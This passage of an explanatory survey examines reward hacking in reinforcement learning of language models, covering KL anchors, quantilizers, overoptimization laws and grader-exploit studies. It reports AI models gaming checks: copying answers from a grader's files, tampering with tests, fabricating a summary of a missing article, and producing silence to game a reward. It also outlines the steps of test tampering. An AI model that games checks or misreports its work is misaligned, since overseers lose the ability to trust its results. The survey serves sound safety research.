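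RL on the six-step task itself could hardly have started this process, because with 256 answers per training step, the original model would succeed only about once every 250,000 training steps. After the individual skills improve, the model would produce about four successes per training step, and RL could reinforce the whole sequence. In practice, the sequence was outside the base model's support, even though each of its parts was well within it.

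Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, call this obstacle the multiplicative barrier. In their example, raising the success rate of each step from 30% to 70% raises the chance of completing five steps from 0.24% to 17%. They tested the idea with invented algebra, including operations based on an Enigma machine and a Rubik's Cube, so that models could not rely on memorised answers. They ran RL on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models using only problems with one operation, then tested them on problems that chained two to five operations.

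After training, the models succeeded at least one time in eight on 22.6% of the problems that their starting versions had failed in all 128 attempts. Their average success rate on these problems was about 60%. Success on the longer problems also closely tracked the product of the success rates on the individual steps, as expected from the barrier. However, Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations that they had previously done well.

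The result also helps reconcile the two sides of the debate. RL strengthened skills that the models already had, as Yue and colleagues would expect, and this made new problems solvable in practice. But here too, failing 128 attempts is weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. A starting model with a success rate of 0.24% would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, but would very probably succeed within a few thousand. In the six-step example, even 8,192 attempts would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a success. Real steps are also not independent, because an early misunderstanding can spoil all the later ones.

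### From correct solutions to exploits

An exploit that takes six unlikely steps, like a correct solution of the same kind, can become practical if training makes each step more likely. The gains multiply across the steps, so a modest increase at each one can greatly increase the probability of the whole sequence.

Each step of an exploit can look ordinary. An agent that tampers with its tests might list the files, find the script that runs the tests, work out how the script records a pass, edit the script and run it again. Software engineers do all of this for legitimate reasons, so RL on honest coding tasks could make a model better at every step. In principle, a model could become much better at such an exploit even if no grader accepted one during training.

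But the model also has to choose to tamper with the tests. Suppose it makes that choice once in 1,000 attempts, and that carrying it out takes five technical steps. If training raises the probability of completing each step from 0.05 to 0.5, the exploit goes from once in 3.2 billion attempts to once in 32,000. It is then 100,000 times more common but still rare, because training on honest tasks may not make the model more inclined to cheat. If the grader then accepts one of these rare exploits, RL can start to increase that inclination too.

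Information from the environment should carry over too. Suppose a coding task stores its expected outputs in a file whose name is eight random letters. A model that has to guess the name has about 209 billion possibilities to try, but an agent that can list the directory can find it with one command. The base model might use the file just as readily if someone put the listing in its prompt. RL affects how often the agent looks and how it uses what it finds, but the new information comes from the environment.

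As RL concentrates a model's answers and reduces coverage, some rare exploits may disappear along with rare solutions. This loss of variety would not make the model much safer if it concentrated on an exploit that worked.

None of these pass@k studies tests these predictions directly. They count how many problems a model can solve, so the count would not change if an RL-trained model discovered a completely new exploit for a coding problem that its base model already solved honestly. A direct test would take the exploits that a trained model uses, sample its base model thousands of times on the same problems, and use a more secure grader to separate the exploits from correct answers. Both models would need the same tools and number of rounds. *Steering RL Training* offers a partial comparison, in which the model already tried the loophole before RL, often enough for it to turn up in about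 1,000 samples.

An exploit can be easier to find than a solution. If a grader accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, a model is at least as likely to pass as to be right, and on hard problems it can be far more likely to pass. Suppose an honest solution takes 12 steps and the model has a 0.5 probability of getting each one right, so it succeeds once in 4,096 attempts on average. Making the tests always pass might take only two steps, and even at a probability of 0.1 each, the model would manage this once in 100 attempts. A harder problem would add steps to the solution but not to the exploit. One exploit can also work on many problems, as the lone "{" did with some judges, whereas each problem usually needs its own solution.

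This advantage depends on the grader. With thousands of hidden tests, a correct Fibonacci program would be much easier to write than a lookup table. Fooling a well-designed proof checker could require finding an unknown flaw, which may be harder than proving the theorem.

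## Does keeping a model close to its base model hold exploits back?

A base model that imitates human text might produce a given exploit only once in a million answers. Developers can try to keep it that rare by penalising the model for moving away from the base model during RL, as RLHF usually does. How well this works depends on how rarely the base model produces exploits and how large the penalty is for making a rare behaviour common.

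### A guarantee for a cautious imitator

Even pure imitation can go wrong once the imitator starts to act, because one odd action can lead to situations the demonstrator never faced. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator for which they could bound this risk. It weights candidate models of the demonstrator by how well they have predicted the demonstrator's actions so far. At each step, it gives every action the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

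In their toy example, the demonstrator picks restaurant features for three clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. For one combination of features, the leading candidates gave probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left.

Their theorem covers any event that the demonstrator would cause with probability P within t steps. For very small P, the imitator's chance of causing it is at most roughly

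t² s / (ln(1/P))³

where s depends on the number of possible actions and on how the imitator is set up. The proof requires that the true demonstrator is one of the candidates, that the environment and the demonstrator do not react to who chose an action, and that the demonstrator is available to answer queries. The bound also leaves out runs in which the true demonstrator drops out of the leading candidates. The designers can make such runs unlikely if they have a good estimate of the demonstrator's prior weight.

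The bound shrinks very slowly as P falls. For a single step with two possible actions, a prior weight of 0.1 on the true demonstrator and a cutoff of 0.01 for leading candidates, the full formula falls below 1 only when P is under about 10⁻³⁴⁶. The theorem shows that an imitator can preserve a demonstrator's caution in principle, but it gives no useful figure for a real system. Ordinary language models also lack the feature the proof depends on, since they produce a next token however uncertain they are.

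### What a KL penalty does to a rare exploit

The usual anchor is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and a base model π₀, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

summed over all possible answers y and measured in nats. KL-regularised RL maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β means a tighter anchor.

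The appendix of *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy for this objective. It adds a multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to one, then sets the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

R(y) − β[ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

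Reassuringly, if two answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps their relative frequency the same as in the base model. In the Fibonacci example, the base model wrote 60 correct programs for every lookup table, and the optimal policy does too, however small β is, so the table's share cannot rise above about 1.6%. Without a penalty, a policy that wrote only lookup tables would earn just as much as one that wrote only correct programs.

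This protection fails when the exploit gets a higher reward than honest answers. If a problem is so hard that the grader accepts only the exploit, the exploit's odds can grow by a factor of exp(1/β) despite the penalty. At β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million exploit reaches 2% of answers. At β = 0.05 it is about 485 million, and nearly every answer is the exploit. A small difference in reward can also be enough. Suppose honest programs get 0.9 for passing most of the tests and an exploit gets 1. At β = 0.01, an exploit that began 1,000 times rarer than the honest programs ends up 22 times more common.

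Raising an exploit's probability from p₀ to p, while leaving everything else in proportion, costs

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

The table applies this to exploits of different rarity. The last column assumes a reward of 1 for the exploit and 0 for every other answer.

| How often the base model produces the exploit | KL cost of raising it to 50% | Value of β at which the best policy produces it 50% of the time |
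|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 answers | 1.6 nats | 0.22 |
| Once in 10,000 | 3.9 nats | 0.11 |
| Once in a million | 6.2 nats | 0.07 |
| Once in a billion | 9.7 nats | 0.05 |

The KL divergence from the base model grows only with the logarithm of the exploit's rarity, so an exploit that is 1,000 times rarer adds about 3.5 nats more. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, 6.2 nats is about 0.006 nats per token.

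Learning to do a task honestly can move a model as far from its base model as learning to cheat. In *Steering RL Training*, use of the loophole rose from 0.09% to about 79% of answers, which requires a KL divergence of at least 5.0 nats from the base model. Improving a model's success rate from 5% to 50% on each of six independent steps also requires 5.0 nats. A limit loose enough to allow that improvement would also have allowed the rise in loophole use.

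### Capping the increase for every answer

KL divergence is an average, so a policy can stay within a KL limit while making one answer vastly more common. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers instead limit how much more likely each answer can become. A q-quantilizer ranks answers by the proxy and samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 0.01, it samples from the top 1%, which makes those answers 100 times as likely as before and excludes the rest. Since no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the expected amount of any harm can grow by at most the same factor, even if nobody has thought to measure that harm. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, adds that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

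Suppose an exploit appears once in a million answers and does $10 million of damage. Sampling from the base model then costs $10 per answer on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer costs at most $1,000 on average. A system that always gives the highest-scoring answer could cost $10 million every time. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base model is 4.6 nats. Another policy with the same divergence could produce the exploit 38% of the time if all of that divergence went toward making the exploit more likely, compared with at most 0.01% for the quantilizer.

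The guarantee weakens when an agent quantilizes many small decisions separately. In the earlier six-step example, applying a 0.1-quantilizer to each step could make every step ten times as likely to succeed, which would make the whole sequence a million times as likely. Ranking whole sequences would restore the tenfold limit, but the system would have to generate and score complete plans before choosing one.

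*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) worked out when the guarantee is useful. It treats the true value of an action as its proxy reward plus a hidden part that the designers left out. If the hidden part can only be a loss, and the demonstrators' average hidden loss is at most k, a quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most k/q. The reasoning, according to *when to use quantilization*, is that teachers may forget to mention some failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If hidden losses have a known limit and hidden gains do not, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has the better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

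Carey also tested quantilizers on two control tasks and a pinball game. They beat RL agents trained on the proxy in all three, but only one quantilizer, on one of the control tasks, did substantially better than plain imitation. On the other control task and on pinball, the only environment with a theoretical guarantee, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Small datasets may partly explain this, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four.

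### Behaviour that the imitator cannot rule out

All these anchors are only as good as the base model, which approximates the people it learned from. Suppose a trusted engineer never disables a monitor, but a model of that engineer gives the action a probability of 1% because of its uncertainty. The model is only 0.01 nats away from the engineer by the measure that pretraining minimises. A policy that disables the monitor 1% of the time then has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the engineer.

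Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this gap is largest in new situations. Their theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that might describe a trusted person's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. One such program behaves like the person until some event happens, then does whatever earns the most reward. If the event has never happened, no amount of data counts against this program. If adding the switch makes the program 100 bits longer than one that always behaves like the person, it keeps at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of that program's weight. A policy can therefore switch to reward maximisation with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 69 nats over its remaining lifetime.

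The theorem requires an unprecedented event, and its bound is tight only if the event and the reward function are simple to describe. It shows that some policy close to the base model gets near-maximal reward, but whether that policy is harmful depends on the reward function. More training data helps very little. Simple events that have never happened become rarer as data accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

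The researchers looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An RL agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified base model played the student. A classifier rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The researchers set a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on the agent's divergence from the base model over the whole conversation. They had found a fixed penalty difficult to tune, because the agent either ignored it after discovering a high-scoring strategy or never started learning.

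With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because silence is easy to predict once it has begun. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% of those with the 10-nat agent. Lengthening the conversations without raising the budget lowered the KL divergence per token but did not make empty replies less frequent. Per-token limits can therefore give a misleading impression of safety.

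A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. This suggests the agent was further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it. The experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem, because Mixtral is far from an ideal Bayesian imitator and the silence exploited a crude reward.

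As a remedy, they propose using the cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda as the anchor. As long as the true demonstrator stays among the leading candidates, that imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A model that stays within a KL budget of the imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the demonstrator. When they proposed this, nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator for language models.

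### Rewards with extreme values

A KL budget can also fail in familiar situations if rewards are sometimes enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if a base model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

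For instance, suppose the base model has a one in a billion chance of getting a reward of about 1,000 and a one in 10¹⁸ chance of getting a reward of about a million. Raising the first probability to 1% adds 10 to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base model. Raising the second to one in 100,000 also adds 10 but requires only 0.0003 nats, so the model can exploit more extreme rewards with less divergence.

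If the true value of answers is light-tailed and the reward's heavy tail comes from errors, such a policy has barely more true value than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove a more hopeful result, in which weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. This requires that the error and the true value be independent and both light-tailed, that the true value have no upper limit, and that the reward have a continuous distribution. Neither theorem shows which policy training will find.

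Rewards from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. A search also turned up token sequences with unusually high rewards, but using the best one in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence from the base model for almost no gain in average reward.

A test suite that awards 1 or 0 cannot cause catastrophic Goodhart, because its reward is bounded. Training on it can still make a one-in-a-million exploit common at a KL divergence of 6.2 nats from the base model. Some automatic checks have open-ended scores. If the reward is how many times faster a program runs, a program that tampers with the timer could appear a million times faster. Capping the reward would remove this incentive, but can distort the task. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, capping a stock-trading agent's rewards would mean they no longer reflected the size of its biggest gains and losses.

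### When more optimisation makes answers worse

The best-known measurements of how far a model can safely drift come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

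RL: d(α − β ln d)

best of n: d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Both curves rise and then fall. For best of n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

Gao and colleagues trained most of their policies without a KL penalty. When they added one, the proxy score at a given divergence improved but the gold score did not, so the gap between them widened. The penalty acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty can limit the damage from a bad proxy but does not steer the policy towards actually better answers.

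The decline seems to conflict with the optimistic theorem of Kwa and colleagues, since the reward models looked light-tailed. To explain this, they suggest that errors depend on quality, so the features that fool a reward model also tend to make answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a similar curve fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. In those experiments, policies with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length, so keeping a model close to its base model may favour the simplest exploits.

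Over-optimisation is common but not universal. In *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimised proxies in small artificial environments and found that true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of cases. They explain the fall geometrically. At first, a policy can improve on both the proxy and the true reward. Once it reaches a limit on what any policy can do, it can improve on the proxy only by moving along that limit, which may lower the true reward. From this they derive a rule for when to stop optimising.

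The right stopping point also depends on the quality of the proxy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. More preference data lets a policy move further from its base model before the proxy becomes unreliable, but doubling the useful KL budget requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

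### Anchors in verifiable-reward training

These curves come from learned reward models, whose errors tend to grow as answers become less like their training data. A flawed unit test, by contrast, passes a lookup table at the start of training as well as at the end. The curves are therefore weak evidence of how much a KL penalty reduces exploits under RLVR. A direct experiment would run the same recipe with several penalties, including none, and compare exploit rates at the same true accuracy.

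In long training runs, the penalty holds exploits back less if the reference model is reset along the way, as it is in ProRL. If each phase between resets reached its optimum, n phases would multiply the base probabilities by exp(nR/β), the same as one phase with a penalty n times weaker. At β = 0.5, a single phase multiplies an exploit's odds by only 7.4 when nothing else earns a reward. After seven phases at the same β, an exploit that began at one in a million would make up 55% of answers.

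## Why has training on verifiable rewards drawn more reward hacking?

Many of the best-known cases of reward hacking since late 2024 involve reasoning models, which developers train heavily on verifiable rewards. The automatic checks behind these rewards can miss what developers care about. A compiler, for example, establishes only that a program compiles, not that it does the task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, describes how widely researchers have assumed that automatic checks are harder to fool than learned reward models. It cites an earlier survey that presented training on verifiable rewards as effectively eliminating reward hacking, since a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

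### What an automatic check can miss

The optimistic view fits short mathematical answers best. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on the maths benchmark MATH-500 but accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. But even a perfect checker evaluates only the final answer, so a model that guesses that the primes below 20 add up to 77 gets the same reward as one that adds them.

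Test suites for code tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong code, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. When researchers gave the programming benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests, models' pass@k scores fell by up to 28.9%. An automated attacker found patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software.

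Agents can sometimes also reach the files used to score them. In one task from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), an agent had to search a large log for certain records, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the directory, found an index file belonging to the grader, and copied the answers from it in two calls. A chatbot trained on people's preferences usually has no such file to open.

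Some tasks are faulty. If a unit test checks for the wrong output, a correct program fails while one that special-cases the test passes, so RL reinforces the exploit. Formal proof tasks can be faulty too. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. One audit of five benchmarks reported 4,833 issues of this general kind, including statements that were trivially true or could not be proved.

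Finally, a program makes the same mistake every time. Random mistakes do much less harm. If a grader accepts a random share a of wrong answers and rejects a random share b of correct ones, a wrong answer earns a on average and a correct one earns 1 − b. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

With a at 0.2 and b at 0.1, J is 0.7, so correct answers still receive more reward on average and training moves towards them. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards.

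Grader errors do much more harm when a model can trigger them at will. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted errors in the grader for simple arithmetic tasks. When the grader rewarded the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Li and colleagues' experiments with a tiny multiplication model also support this. The number of problems on which the grader accepted the same wrong answer explained 43% of the variation in how far training favoured wrong answers over correct ones, while the grader's overall false-positive rate explained 12%.

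### Changing only the checker

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a weak check causes exploits. In its puzzles, the model is given descriptions of trains and told which ones go east. It has to find a rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model can instead list the answers, such as "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east". A checker that only compares the output with the given examples accepts both the rule and the list.

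Helff and colleagues built a second checker that renames all the trains and cars before testing the output. A real rule, such as one about red cars, still works because renaming doesn't change a car's color, but a list of trains fails because its names no longer match any train. Any output that passes the original checker and fails the second one counts as a shortcut.

They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, which had already been fine-tuned, for about 500 steps each. The two runs differed only in the checker. In the copy trained on the original checker, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, the original checker's score kept rising while the stricter checker's score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the copy trained on the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

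This shows that a weak checker can cause a model to learn an exploit during RLVR, and that a better checker can prevent it. But the evidence is only one run with each checker, on one kind of puzzle and a fairly small model.

The researchers also gave 1,000 puzzles to a range of existing models.

| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | Presumably | 0 |
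| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumably | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumably | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 368 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes, for longer | 13 |
| Ministral-3, three sizes | No | 0 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | Presumably not | 0 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Every model that took one does appear to have been trained this way, though the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo-3 32B was also trained with RLVR but took no shortcuts. The Ministral models were trained using RL with a judging model instead of an automatic check, so they would be a useful comparison, but only about half of their outputs were valid enough to test. The two OLMo models are more informative because, according to Helff and colleagues, their training differed only in the length of RLVR, and only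 the one with more RLVR took shortcuts.

### The same model before and after RL

Training experiments like this use simple tasks, so researchers have also compared released models from before and after RL. Thaman's benchmark tests agents on office-like technical work, such as cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged files. A sandbox records every command the agents run, and fixed rules flag exploits in the record. In the pair of DeepSeek models that *EvalSafetyGap* cites, V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and the RL-trained R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The difference appeared in all four types of task.

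R1-Zero and V3 share an architecture and pretraining, but Thaman calls the comparison observational because everything after pretraining could differ. R1-Zero went straight from the base model to RL, while V3's later training was mostly SFT. Some of the gap could therefore come from good habits V3 learned by imitation rather than bad habits R1-Zero learned from reward.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of open models across eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one setting, a customer-service agent could avoid bad ratings by giving the feedback link only to friendly customers. In another, the agent had to complete several written tasks, but one task file was empty. The scoring script checked only that each task had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which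 they also tested, read the script and made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

In all four pairs, the model with RL exploited its task more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. (A 170% increase would raise a rate from 10% to 27%.) The smallest increase was in an OLMo pair whose starting model had already been fine-tuned on text written by two RL-trained reasoning models, so the starting model may have learned some of their behavior by imitation.

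Exploits rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. That is what one would expect if models had learned to exploit coding graders during RL and carried the habit over, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did not have the training records that could confirm it. RL may instead have taught a general style of reasoning that happens to find exploits. Some of the models without RL also struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill.

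### Hard tasks and reachable graders

Difficulty seems to matter even without heavy RL. Thaman made harder versions of the same tasks, with more data, decoys and tighter time limits, but left the opportunities for exploits unchanged. The median honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23, and all 13 models used more exploits. The exploit rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero, from 0.6% to 3.9% for V3, and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, although this last change is too small to be significant by itself.

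RLVR probably strengthens the effect of difficulty, because exploits that the verifier accepts get a larger advantage on hard prompts. But Thaman's test came after training, so it shows that difficulty leads models to use exploits, not how they learned them.

Thaman also used the benchmark to test how access to the grader affects the exploit rate. The ordinary setup followed common practice by letting the agent read the scoring scripts and other files near its task. Thaman then protected those files, tightened the rules for reading the agent's output, checked each step separately and randomised some intermediate results. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative fall of 87.7%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Stricter boundaries around the grader reduced exploits by 41.5% when applied alone, and limiting file access reduced them by 36.9%.

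So most of these exploits depended on weaknesses that developers could remove, and the agents could mostly finish the work without the exploits. The experiment does not show whether a model trained in the protected setup would have been less likely to exploit an unprotected one.

Letting models decline a faulty task can also help. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they could not complete, the rate of made-up answers to the empty file fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which was at 7%. A similar option worked less well on coding problems with an incorrect unit test, where some models still wrote code to pass the test instead of withdrawing.

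### What else changed at the same time

Models became more capable as RLVR spread, which could explain some of the increase. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which more capable policies sometimes exploited a badly specified reward much more. Similarly, GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts with more reasoning effort. But a more capable model also has less need to cheat, and GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts than GPT-5 nano. On Thaman's standard tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had almost the same success rate, 88.5% and 87.9%, yet Opus 4.5 had no detected exploits while o3 used them in 11.8% of cases. Something other than capability must explain that difference, and the obvious candidate is how each company trained its model.

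Tools are another possible cause. Unlike a model that only writes text, an agent with a command line can edit a test or read an answer file, so it must have more exploits available. Models can hack rewards without tools, though, as the models that listed trains did. Gupta and Joshi found audits of graders for agents but no training studies, so claims about how tools affect what models learn during RL are mostly inference.

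Researchers may also be finding more reward hacking because they are looking harder and have better ways to recognise it. A program with stored answers fails when someone runs it on new inputs. Flattery or padding that earns undeserved reward from a reward model doesn't fail so clearly, so people could easily undercount it. None of these studies estimates how much of the apparent increase comes from better detection, so it is difficult to say how much reward hacking has really increased.

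The remaining explanation is that models learned to cheat from text, and RL did not create the habit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) supports this for one kind of error. In a preregistered experiment, it compared training on a programming benchmark's original, incomplete tests with training on stricter ones. The weaker tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2 points. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps, and the base model seems to have already produced the same kinds of wrong programs. Most were ordinary mistakes that happened to pass, and they may have been too varied for RL to turn into a habit.

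Models did badly on the hidden safety measure in Çağatan and Zhao's text-based safety games without any training on the games, which seems at first to support inheritance more strongly. In a boat-racing game modelled on the CoastRunners problem, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares to collect points instead of completing laps. In another game, all four models took a shortcut through a penalised square whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points on the visible reward in that game and 13.4 on the hidden one.

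But developers had already trained these models after pretraining, using undisclosed methods that typically include RL on code and mathematics, and Çağatan and Zhao say that this makes it impossible to isolate the effect of RL. The prompts also left out the goal and the safety rule, so some of the bad scores may be due to this missing information. When the researchers told one Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, though a reasoning model from the same family scored 48 without that instruction.

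For a cleaner comparison, Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models on the visible reward. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both measures, with no gap like the one in the larger models. Afterwards, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters averaged about 22 on the boat race's visible reward and about 0 on its hidden one, where completing laps would have earned about 50. RL clearly produced this gap. However, the models could barely play before training, so they couldn't have shown whether they would cheat. The result therefore doesn't show whether RL made them more inclined to cheat or only more able to.

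### Is verifiability at fault, or the quality of the grader?

If automatic checking were itself the cause of the reward hacking, training with graders that use judgement should produce less of it. Rubric-based training can test this. Developers write a list of criteria for each prompt, such as "mentions the risk of kidney damage", and a language model checks which ones an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions. They trained one version with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models that were not used in training served as a reference panel.

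Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. The two graders made similar kinds of mistakes. For instance, both often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion.

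A better grader solved only part of the problem. When a model was trained with the strong grader on medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges who compared answers without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also much longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and under 9% to errors or things it should avoid. Like a test suite with too few tests, the rubrics left out much of what people want, even though the grader applied them well.

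The starting model matters too. *OPD Before RL* (2026) used the same kind of rubric training on science questions with two different starting models. One had been trained by SFT on a teacher's answers written to satisfy the rubrics. The other had practised on its own answers with guidance from a teacher (on-policy distillation). After 600 steps of RL, 75.2% of the first model's answers contained phrases claiming to be correct or to meet the requirements, compared with 1.7% of the second's. When the researchers told the grader to give no credit for such claims alone, the first model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. In this case, the first model seems to have learned the exploit through imitation, and RL then made it more common.

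Exact checks can be safe to train on when they cover the whole task. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used rules that decide whether an agent may take some action, such as opening a file in the cloud. A computer can apply these rules exactly, so the paper could compare an exact reward with seven deliberately damaged versions. In every repeated run, training on one grader that accepted too much led to a lower true reward than training on the exact grader. A second over-accepting grader did even more harm. All of these graders were automatic, so the harm must have come from their errors.

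Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when such errors make a model worse. Let p be the share of answers the grader accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are exploits, and assume that the grader never rejects a correct answer. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 40%, correct answers fall from 54% to 48% although the reward has gone up by a third. In general, correctness falls whenever

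p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

They also prove that no one can detect this from the training record alone. A grader could accept exactly the same answers in two worlds, with some of those answers wrong in only one of them. Training would proceed identically in both, so any monitor that relies only on the record must give the same result in both. Telling them apart requires outside knowledge of which answers are correct.

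In a small experiment, Moya and colleagues asked a model with half a billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and the prompt included a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. After RL, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. When the researchers properly checked a quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted the training to make the exploits they found less likely, 95.2% of answers were correct. They had built the task to be exploitable and had taught the model the exploit beforehand, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary training.

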